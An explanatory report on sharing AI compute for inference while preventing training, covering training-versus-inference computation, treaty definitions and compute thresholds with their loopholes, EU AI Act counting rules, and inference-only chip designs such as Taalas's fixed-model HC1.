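# Sharing AI Compute for Inference While Preventing Its Use for Training

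## What would it mean to share compute for inference only?

Inference-only compute sharing is a proposed arrangement in which a supplier gives a recipient computing power, or "compute", to run artificial intelligence (AI) models, on condition that the recipient does not use it to train advanced models of its own. The supplier could be, for example, a country that controls the sale of advanced AI chips. A verifier checks how the recipient uses the compute. Parts of the idea appear in writing on export controls, AI treaties and spreading the economic gains from AI. The arrangement is attractive because a hospital or a tax office gets most of what it wants from AI by running a finished model, while many of the dangers that worry governments would come from someone building a more capable one.

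Sharing compute for inference only is difficult because the same chips usually do both training and inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI system into a development phase, in which developers train and refine a model, and a deployment phase, in which many copies of it run. A treaty can easily name these phases, but whether anyone can restrict a data center to deployment depends on what the chips do differently in each.

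### How a model trains and how it runs

A large language model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass, the chips multiply numbers representing the input tokens by the weights of one layer, then pass the results to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. Inference means running the model this way without changing its weights.

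Training is computation that changes the weights. Like inference, it begins with a forward pass, but the training text already contains the right continuation, so the software can measure the prediction's error. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. A program called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Common optimizers also store two more numbers for every weight, a running average of its past gradients and one of their squares, which are together called the optimizer state. Inference doesn't need gradients or optimizer state.

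Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. The usual estimate for a forward pass is 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much, because at every layer the chips must both carry the error signal back to the layer before and compute the gradients for the layer's own weights, and each of these requires about as much work as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. These approximations leave out the attention calculations, which grow with the length of the text, and for models that use only some of their weights on each token, only the active weights count. About a third of the arithmetic in an ordinary training run is thus the same forward pass that makes up inference, which makes it harder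 to separate the two activities.

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Decode is slow because the chips must fetch the weights from memory again at every step and do little arithmetic with each fetch. Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so that they share each fetch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a throughput of about 5,000 tokens per second in prefill and 1,000 in decode for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, running on 16 chips. Because prefill does heavy arithmetic in parallel, it resembles the forward half of training much more closely than decode does.

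Training and inference differ more sharply in how copies of a model interact. One group of chips would take far too long to process a frontier model's training text, so developers load a copy of the model onto each of many groups and give each group a different share of the text. The copies must stay identical, so after each batch the groups pool their gradients and apply the same update. Most of Llama 3.1 405B's main training ran on pods (groups of chips joined by fast links) of 128 Nvidia H100 chips, with a batch every 6.2 seconds. If each gradient value takes 16 bits, as Scher and Thiergart assume, each pod must send about 810 gigabytes and receive the same amount for every batch.

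Copies of a model that serve users don't need to communicate with each other, because each one answers its own requests. The prompts and answers they exchange with users contain little data, since 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary. Inference on a large model still requires fast links *within* a pod, because a single copy may be too big for one chip.

### A worked example

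Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Serving a billion tokens a day with the same model, perhaps as a million exchanges of a thousand tokens each, takes 2 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. At this rate, the service would need 45,000 days, about 123 years, to use as many FLOP as the training run.

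This comparison overstates how far the recipient is from a training run, because it counts arithmetic, while the supplier provides chips. Based on the Llama figures above, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training but only about 5 × 10¹³ in decode, where it spends much of its time waiting for memory. If the smaller model runs at similar rates and all of the billion tokens are generated in decode, the service occupies about 32 chips. Those chips would finish the run in about 15 years if switched to training.

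A training run that would still take fifteen years is no threat, but a billion tokens a day is also not much of a benefit to a country. Suppose instead that 50 million people each use 20,000 tokens a day, which is little for someone who uses an AI agent to write software. That comes to a trillion tokens a day, and serving them would take about 32,000 chips on the same assumptions. If their links were fast enough, those chips could complete the training run in under six days.

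The estimate is rough, and operators with larger pods may get much more out of each chip. But even if serving were as efficient as training, the country would need about 4,000 chips, which could still complete the run in 45 days. Frontier developers now train with much more compute than in this example, so their runs would take longer on these chips, but national demand for inference can also grow. Enough compute to serve a large population well is enough to train a substantial model, so a supplier cannot rely on the size of the allotment alone to prevent training.

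### The bargain and its proponents

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier offers the benefits of running AI and the recipient agrees not to train frontier models. The supplier could provide raw compute, either as chips or as rented machine time, and let the recipient choose which programs to run. It could also keep the machines and the model weights and sell only the model's outputs as a hosted service. A country with no prospect of training a frontier model gives up little by agreeing, at least in the near term, but a rival power gives up a great deal and so has more reason to cheat.

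Research on "benefit sharing" gives reasons to offer other states access to AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives behind calls for wider access: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the leading states. The geopolitical motive leads most directly to a bargain, in which states could make access to AI's benefits conditional on cooperation over safety. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s similarly promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. A state that trusts the offer may also see less reason to enter a risky race. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also links redistribution of gains and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

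Not everyone who favors sharing compute would limit it to inference. Dennis and colleagues see compute as useful partly because recipients can train new models, fine-tune existing ones (train them further for a particular purpose) or power applications. They hope that local developers will build systems suited to their own languages, health problems and farming. A strict ban on training would rule out much of that work, because it changes a model's weights. They also warn that suppliers might withdraw promised benefits after a country depends on them, and that restrictions on developing competing models could keep a recipient from building its own capabilities. A government that wants self-determination may therefore see inference-only sharing more as a source of dependence than as a benefit.

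Export-control analysts start from the supplier's fear that chips sold without limits on use can be used for training. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that its decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there helps Chinese firms, in the short term, make up their shortage of compute for training frontier models. Some analysts have therefore looked for options between refusing a sale and making it unconditionally. In a 2024 working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined hardware features that could make advanced chips safer to export. One of these, a "Fixed Set" design, would confine a chip's fast connections to a small, unchanging group of chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a similar approach, in which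 the US government would permit extra exports to less trusted destinations if the chips carried certified security mechanisms.

Treaty proposals apply the same trade, access in return for restraint, on a larger scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that accept verifiable safeguards could buy state-of-the-art chips in large numbers, and the parties would restrict large exports to everyone else. The restraint is different here, since the plan is meant to make safe frontier training possible and does not reserve the chips for inference.

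The closest technical match is Scher and Thiergart's work on how governments could confirm that known data centres are not conducting training above an agreed threshold. Among other methods, they favour slowing the links between pods so that text can still pass but gradients take too long to be useful, an idea they credit to Kulp and colleagues. They also list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development must start early. They want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, and they allow inference mainly because a limit on training need not stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to deliberately offering inference-only access. It proposes secure processors that would let one state run another's model privately and irrevocably on its own chips, without being able to modify the model or pass it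 on.

### Three claims to test

The bargain depends on three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Training involves a backward pass, optimizer state and gradient traffic, which give grounds for thinking it can be told apart from inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes how compute is split between training and inference among the things verifiers could check now or in the near future. That judgment may hold when the operator cooperates, but it is less convincing when the operator is trying to hide something. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a chip's work from outside signs such as power consumption would be difficult against a well-resourced state.

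Another claim is that the recipient can be held to inference. A verifier who knows exactly what training looks like may still lack access to the machines, or may detect a violation too late to stop it. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the sharing of AI chips is verifiable today only "with political limitations", because the sender must find the risk of misuse tolerable. They expect that risk to remain the crucial limit even as verification tools improve. Hardware that enforces the rules could reduce the risk, but experts disagree widely about whether such hardware can be built to withstand attacks by a state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

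The remaining claim is that limiting the recipient to inference preserves what the supplier wanted to protect, which depends on the supplier's aim. The supplier may want to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, which is the purpose of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), or may want to keep a lead over a rival. Inference could undermine either aim even if the recipient never trains on the shared chips. The recipient could use them to generate synthetic data, meaning model outputs kept as training material, and then train a model on that data using other machines. More compute during inference can also improve a finished model's answers, as Dennis and colleagues note for mathematics and general reasoning.

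Even a recipient that complies fully for years may become more dangerous to the supplier as its stock of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier AI between rival powers and finds that as compute grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. Others then have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9. Chips shared for inference would add to the compute available for such a project if the recipient could use them for training.

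## What exactly would the arrangement prohibit?

An agreement that allows inference and forbids training needs a definition of training. Defining it as computation that changes a model's weights works well for a frontier developer's main training run, but leaves doubt about many smaller activities. Negotiators could choose from at least four rules. A weight ban would forbid the recipient from changing any model's weights on the shared chips. A backward-pass ban would forbid the step that computes gradients. A compute threshold would allow training up to a set number of FLOP. A contribution ban would forbid any activity that helps build a frontier model, even if no weights change on the shared chips.

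### Hard cases

Full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, is the easiest case. A weight ban and a backward-pass ban both forbid it, whatever its purpose. A threshold forbids it only if the run is large, and a contribution ban forbids it only if the result is a frontier model or contributes to one.

Many users train only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original weights frozen. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer with a weight matrix W uses W + BA instead, where B and A are two thin matrices that the user trains. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million weights. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many. A recipient could argue that the model's own weights never changed, so a ban on changing weights would have to cover any trained numbers that alter how the model processes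 its input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that training takes 4 FLOP per token for each frozen weight, compared with 6 for an ordinary one. A LoRA run therefore takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning on the same text, despite the adapter's small size.

A service can also keep learning after its release by updating its weights from conversations with users. If the 70-billion-parameter service described earlier trained once on each day's billion tokens, it would use 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a day for training. The total would reach 10²² FLOP after 24 days and 10²³ after 238. A weight ban forbids this from the first day. Under a threshold, the service would eventually reach the limit if its daily updates counted as one continuous run, but never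 if each update counted as a separate run.

Some methods change a model's weights without a backward pass. An evolutionary search makes many copies of a model with small random changes, tests each copy, and moves the weights toward the copies that score best. With billions of weights this is usually inefficient, because each trial yields a single score while a backward pass yields a gradient for every weight. But a recipient with plenty of inference chips and no permission to run backward passes would have a reason to try it. The recipient could also make a new model, without training in the usual sense, by averaging the weights of two or more related models. This is called merging, and it takes far less computation than an evolutionary search. Merging a pair of 70-billion-parameter models takes about 140 billion operations, and one chip can do that arithmetic in a fraction of a second.

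Users can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. They can put worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning), or let software store notes from past sessions and insert them into later prompts. Negotiators could hardly forbid this without forbidding most useful inference. They would need to watch for "soft prompts", a variant in which a user puts trained numbers instead of words before the input. The weights stay the same, but the user has run a backward pass to find those numbers.

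The last case is synthetic data that the recipient generates on the shared chips and uses to train a model abroad. Only a contribution ban clearly forbids this. A threshold covers it only if the parties count the compute used to generate the data toward the total for the model trained on it.

| Case | Weight ban | Backward-pass ban | Compute threshold | Contribution ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Covered | Covered | Only above the limit | Only if it helps a frontier model |
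| Small adapters (LoRA) | Covered if adapters count as weights | Covered | Only above the limit | Only if it helps a frontier model |
| Continual learning from users | Covered | Covered if updates use gradients | Only if updates add up | Only if it helps a frontier model |
| Gradient-free search | Covered | Not covered | Only if its forward passes count | Only if it helps a frontier model |
| Merging | Covered if new weights count as a change | Not covered | Only if the source models' compute counts | Only if it helps a frontier model |
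| In-context learning and stored memory | Not covered | Not covered, except soft prompts | Not covered | Only if it helps a frontier model |
| Data for a model trained abroad | Not covered | Not covered | Only if data generation counts | Covered if that model is a frontier model |
| Useful work that the rule forbids | Local-language and medical fine-tuning; small specialized models | Most of the same work, plus some methods for explaining a model's outputs | Very large specialized models | Possibly ordinary AI research, coding help and open publishing |

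The backward-pass ban misses two ways of making new weights and also forbids some work that trains nothing. For example, a doctor may want to know which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis, and one common method computes gradients with respect to the image, which requires a backward pass. The ban is appealing because a chip designer might be able to build it into hardware.

### Adding up the compute

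Treaty proposals that limit training usually set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban training above a specific threshold, and their thresholds span a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four focus on verification and leave the threshold open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), one of the four that specify a threshold, would set it at 10²⁵ FLOP.

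*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the lowest limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, meaning any training of a model after its first large run. The draft includes this limit because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so a treaty cannot recall them, but it can limit how much people modify them.

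The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters with "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This covers ordinary fine-tuning, adapters and evolutionary search, but not prompting. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but its compute limits apply only to processes that optimize parameters. A recipient can therefore generate synthetic data without using any of its allowance.

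The limits apply to each run separately, so a developer can get around them by saving a model and resuming training later as a new run. Suppose a recipient downloads an open model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The recipient trains it further with 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the post-training limit, then starts another run from the resulting weights, and repeats this until it has done ten runs. Each run is within the limit, but together they use 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the limit for a single run.

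This is a significant amount of compute. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's compute for post-training to improve its reasoning, which would be roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a national AI service could finish all ten runs in less than 20 hours if they worked as fast as chips in an ordinary training run.

Under the draft, inspectors would have to approve each of the ten runs, and they could refuse the second. The recipient could then divide the work into a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which come to the same total. Each would take about 12 minutes on those chips, and none would be large enough to need approval. Inspectors at the data center might reasonably treat them all as one run, but the recipient could argue that they are separate, because neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training contains a rule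 for adding runs together.

The obvious fix is to count both a model's own training and the training of the weights it started from. The parties then have to decide where the count begins. If it includes the original training, the downloaded model starts at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cumulative limit of 10²⁴ would forbid a hospital from training even a small adapter. If it includes only training done since the agreement, the hospital can train its adapter, and the recipient in the example exceeds the 10²³ limit during its second run.

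The count also has to include every site. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and according to its calculations, such a cluster could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. A hundred sites could each train a branch of the same model for a week and then average the branches, using 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once and adding the compute unique to each branch. If the base took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and two branches took 10²³ each, the merged model would count as 5 × 10²³.

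They are more lenient when a developer combines finished models into a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts on each token. For ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, they would by default count only the largest, giving 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, although they accept that a developer could use this to hide compute. This may be tolerable in a law that decides which companies must report and test their models, but it would be an obvious loophole in a ban between rivals. Even a strict formula depends on records from every site, because a model's weights don't reliably show how much compute was used to make it.

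### How the European Union counts

The European Union has already had to answer many of these questions, because some duties under its AI Act depend on how much compute went into a model, though the Act's compute thresholds do not prohibit training. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or certain other kinds of content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

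The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to count compute in their annex, in the copy hosted by PPC Land (2025). For general-purpose models without systemic risk, providers count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. To determine whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, they must use a wider, cumulative count, which includes the forward passes that generate non-public synthetic data. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

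The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. Providers can also leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. If a treaty included the exemption for public data, the recipient could generate data on shared chips, publish it, and train on it elsewhere without any of the generation counting toward the limit.

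Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the compute count, since other developers can reuse it and auditors would struggle to tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the Act, which names synthetic data generation as something to include. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces inputs that depend on the model's current state. This would include the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn Go. The system used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only weight updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

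The Commission's cumulative count handles the chain of ten runs better than the draft treaty does. A developer that starts from existing weights or merges several models must include the compute already used to train them, which gives 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final model in the example. The rule for companies that modify someone else's model is looser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Ten companies could each in turn add 30 percent of the original compute, adding three times the original in total, and none would pass the one-third threshold. A treaty should therefore limit the total compute used to train a model, whoever trains it, and hold the state responsible for all of them.

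The guidelines also allow a provider's estimate to be off by 30 percent. That seems reasonable for deciding who has to report, but a run declared at 8 × 10²² FLOP could actually have used slightly more than 10²³, which the draft treaty would prohibit.

### A rule to check or a rule that fits the risk

The main argument for a narrow rule is that it is easier to verify. To enforce a weight ban, a verifier has to establish what happened on a known set of chips. To enforce a contribution ban, it would also have to learn where the outputs went and what someone did with them, perhaps months later and in another country. A recipient could break such a rule by accident if a developer collected its published translations from the web and trained on them. A vague rule would also make it easier for the supplier to accuse the recipient of cheating if it wanted to end the deal, which poorer countries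 have reason to fear. Scher and colleagues also consider it much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

They made that argument about the models of August 2025, which did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. They also write that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control inference as well as training. The narrow rule is therefore easier to defend when models are weaker.

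The case for a broad rule is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that laws based on the scale of the first training run will miss gains from other sources, such as reasoning at inference time. Small amounts of training can matter too. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. They warn that any definition of what the rule covers will encourage developers to design systems that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

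A fixed threshold also allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can lower them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a treaty proposal that would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for thirty days. Regular reviews would help with gradual progress, but they would do little about a sudden discovery or data exported to another country.

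Scher and colleagues therefore propose both compute limits on training and a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would check the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. This approach may suit a treaty between powers that both fear superintelligence, but a country that only wants to buy inference for its hospitals is much less likely to let foreign officials question its scientists.

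For that country, a weight ban limited to the shared chips looks more practical. The main objection is the loss of local fine-tuning, which the supplier could address by providing a small, separate cluster for training. At 10²² FLOP a week, 16 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens, a large amount of text for adapting a model to a national language or to medical records. The verifier would still have to add up runs on the small cluster, but it could treat any change of weights on the large one as a violation. Neither rule would cover synthetic data, so the recipient would have to make a separate promise about how it uses the outputs, which the supplier could not check by monitoring the chips.

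## Can a chip be built that runs models but cannot train them?

A ban on changing weights would be much easier to enforce if the shared chips were physically unable to change them. Engineers can build such a chip by fixing a finished model's weights in the silicon, and in February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian startup, introduced one that runs an 8-billion-parameter model. Most chips sold for inference instead hold whatever weights the operator loads, and often only cost or missing software keeps people from training on them.

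### What a chip would have to lack

A chip must meet five requirements to train a model. It must be able to change the model's weights. It must store numbers precisely enough to record small changes, because if it stores weights in steps of 0.01, an update of 0.0001 rounds to nothing. It must have room to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass for the backward pass, and it must be able to run the backward pass. Finally, someone must be able to program it, usually with a compiler that translates a description of the model into instructions for the chip.

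| What training needs | Chip tuned for inference | Transformer-only chip | Chip with one model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable weights | Yes | Yes | Only small adapters |
| Precise numbers | Often reduced | Often reduced | Very low precision in the fixed weights |
| Room for intermediate results | Yes, though sometimes little | Depends on the design | Little |
| Backward-pass operations | Yes | Mostly, unless the circuits fix the order of steps | Doubtful |
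| A way to program it | Yes, though the vendor may supply no training software | Limited | Almost none |

The rest of the machine can make up for some of these gaps. An ordinary processor beside the chip can keep a precise copy of the weights and send the chip a rounded one. Developers also save memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them.

Missing software is the weakest obstacle to training models on an inference chip. A 2023 blog post that Scher and Thiergart cite describes a developer repurposing Inferentia, an Amazon inference chip, for training. A state could pay hundreds of engineers to do the same for another chip.

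Making training inefficient is a better obstacle if the slowdown is severe. In the earlier example, 32,000 H100 chips finished a substantial training run in under six days. The same number of chips training ten times more slowly would need about two months, which a patient government would accept. At a hundred times more slowly, the run would take about a year and a half. The supplier would also have to be confident that the slowdown came from the chip's circuits, since better software could remove any part that didn't.

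### Chips tuned for inference

Inference chips differ from general ones mainly because memory limits the speed of decode. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research group, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate that serving 32 users with Llama's 405-billion-parameter model takes about 42 operations for each byte fetched from memory. Their baseline chip, which resembles Nvidia's Blackwell, can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle. The designer of an inference chip can therefore spend less on arithmetic and more on memory. Nvidia's H20 has a similar balance because its arithmetic capacity was reduced to satisfy American export rules. Such a chip can still train models, though more slowly than a general one.

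OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, has a different design but the same weakness: its operator can replace one set of weights with another. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, the chip loads a model's weights once and keeps them in place while the input data streams past, which saves power. SemiAnalysis explains that OpenAI designed for performance per watt because it is short of data center power.

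A chip's number format can limit its use for training, as the history of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) shows. The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, did its main arithmetic on 8-bit integers and was used only for inference. The second generation added a floating-point format suited to training. Google has since designed separate TPUs for training and inference, but that alone doesn't show that the inference chips cannot train. A verifier would want to know which operations Google removed from them.

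Groq, an American chip company, instead makes chips that keep weights in SRAM, a fast writable memory on the chip itself. Its compiler schedules each operation in advance. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says that Nvidia reportedly licensed Groq's inference technology for $20 billion in December 2025 and announced a "Groq 3" processor the following March. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so a chip can hold little of it. Davies and colleagues model an SRAM-only chip with 512 megabytes. At one byte per weight, about 140 such chips could hold a 70-billion-parameter model for inference. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so it would need about 2,200 chips, before counting intermediate results.

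That makes training expensive, but a country with a large inference service might well have 2,200 chips. The compiler's fixed schedule would not do much to prevent training either, because training repeats the same steps for every batch and is about as predictable as inference. Cerebras, another American company, also keeps weights in SRAM, with 44 gigabytes on a chip the size of a wafer. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that this chip can train models as well as run them.

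Scher and Thiergart judged that current inference chips were "not all sufficiently limited" to leave unmonitored, and they listed Groq's chips among those that may need further work. Jalapeño gives little reason to change that judgment, because its weights can still be replaced. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of a properly restricted inference chip as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop.

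### Chips that run only transformers

A designer can go further and build a chip for just one type of neural network. In 2024 the American startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip designed to run only transformers, the type behind almost all large language models. The designer can leave out circuits that only other networks need and use the space for more multiplication circuits. The operator still loads the weights, so the same chip can run different transformers.

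A chip built only for transformers may still have most of the circuits needed to train them. When a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W, the forward pass computes XW. If G is the error signal coming back from the next layer, the backward pass computes GWᵀ to pass the signal on and XᵀG to find the gradients for the weights (ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped). Both are matrix multiplications, which a transformer chip does very well. XᵀG requires multiplying two computed matrices rather than using fixed weights, but the chip must already be able to do this because attention compares tokens in the same way.

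To block training, the circuits themselves would have to enforce the order of operations. For example, the chip could always run whole layers from first to last and release only the final output. Scher and Thiergart think some existing chips may already be limited enough because their order of operations is inflexible, though they expect violators to try hard to get around such limits. One workaround would be to load the transposed weights, Wᵀ, as if they were a model's weights and feed in the error signal as if it were text. This would work if the operator could run a single layer and read the result, so a designer would have to prevent both.

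The designer could also make weights slow to replace. An inference service may load a new model every few weeks, while training changes the weights after every batch. With 16 million tokens per batch, a run on 15 trillion tokens takes about 940,000 updates. If the chip needed ten minutes to accept new weights, loading alone would take almost 18 years. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates. Evolutionary methods might also test small changes without reloading the whole model, so the delay would have to apply to every writable part of the chip. The delay would have an advantage over most software rules because it would not depend on recognizing what the operator was trying to do.

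### Chips with one model fixed in silicon

Taalas makes chips whose weights the operator cannot replace. Its first chip, the HC1, stores Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets permanently in the chip's wiring. SRAM beside it holds the data that changes, including the model's stored calculations for earlier tokens. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip cannot run any other model.

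The operator can still change how much text the model considers and load LoRA adapters. Research designs divide the memory in the same way. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stores the base model in ROM and the adapters in SRAM. *TOM* (2026) describes a design in which the fixed weights and the adapters use the same arithmetic units, one after the other.

*BitROM* (2025) tested 6-bit adapters for models that would sit in ROM and found that they raised the 7-billion-parameter Falcon3-7B's scores by about 8.3 points on two measures of how well its answers matched the correct ones. This mostly helps an inference-only agreement, because the recipient could train adapters on the small monitored cluster described earlier, then load them onto thousands of fixed chips.

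It is less clear whether anyone could train an adapter on the HC1 itself. Ordinary training would have to carry the error signal back through the fixed weights, and Taalas keeps its circuit details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the chip could do this. Evolutionary search needs only forward passes. At the speed Taalas claims, about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, a card could answer a hundred test questions of 500 tokens each in about three seconds. That would allow around 29,000 trials a day, provided the adapters loaded quickly. An adapter with an inner dimension of 16 on every large matrix would have about 42 million numbers, so the search might find something useful. But that is only half a percent as many numbers as the model contains, and the underlying model would still be a small one from 2024. Training an adapter this way would violate a strict weight ban, but it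 would be very unlikely to produce a frontier model.

Fixed chips also weaken the link between serving a large population and being able to train. At the claimed speed, serving a trillion tokens a day, the national demand in the earlier example, would take about 680 HC1 cards drawing about 136 kilowatts, and the recipient could not use them for training. The earlier estimate of 32,000 H100s was for a model nearly nine times as large, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The claimed speed is also Taalas's own measurement, and AI Central noted in March 2026 that nobody had yet published independent tests. Even if ten times as many cards were needed, the recipient still could not train on them.

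The HC1 is therefore a clear exception to Scher and Thiergart's judgment, but so far only for small models. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic admits that the chip's mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights makes the model perform somewhat worse than on a general-purpose chip. He plans a second generation that uses a standard 4-bit format and expects to deploy a frontier model on it this winter.

Future products could undo this benefit by combining fixed chips with general chips that can train models. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and that it planned to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs, which are general chips, in complete systems. A supplier that wanted to share only inference would have to sell the fixed chips without the GPUs.

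### The price of fixing a model

Building a large model into silicon with conventional circuits would be prohibitively expensive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) uses OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B as its example. A conventional circuit needs more than 200 transistors to multiply by a fixed weight, so the whole model would cover about 176,000 square millimeters. The manufacturer would have to divide it among more than 200 different chips, each with its own set of photomasks, the stencils for printing circuits. At $30 million a set, the masks would cost about $6 billion. The paper proposes a denser way of embedding the weights that would cut the number of masks by orders of magnitude.

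Taalas claims to have solved most of this problem by fitting more weights on each chip and changing only two of the chip's hundred or more layers for each new model. According to The Next Platform, Taalas, which sells the chips, says that training a model costs a hundred times as much as getting customized chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that estimate, the chips for a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million. The estimate is harder to apply to large models, which must be split across many different chips. The second generation should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, would need 34 different chips and 68 new masks.

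Time may be a bigger problem than money. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into working cards, while The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* notes that new models now arrive almost monthly, so a chip may be two releases behind when it arrives. A recipient that replaced its cards once a year would be running models between two and fourteen months old, even if the supplier always started with the newest one. The HC1's model was older still, at more than a year and a half when Taalas introduced the chip.

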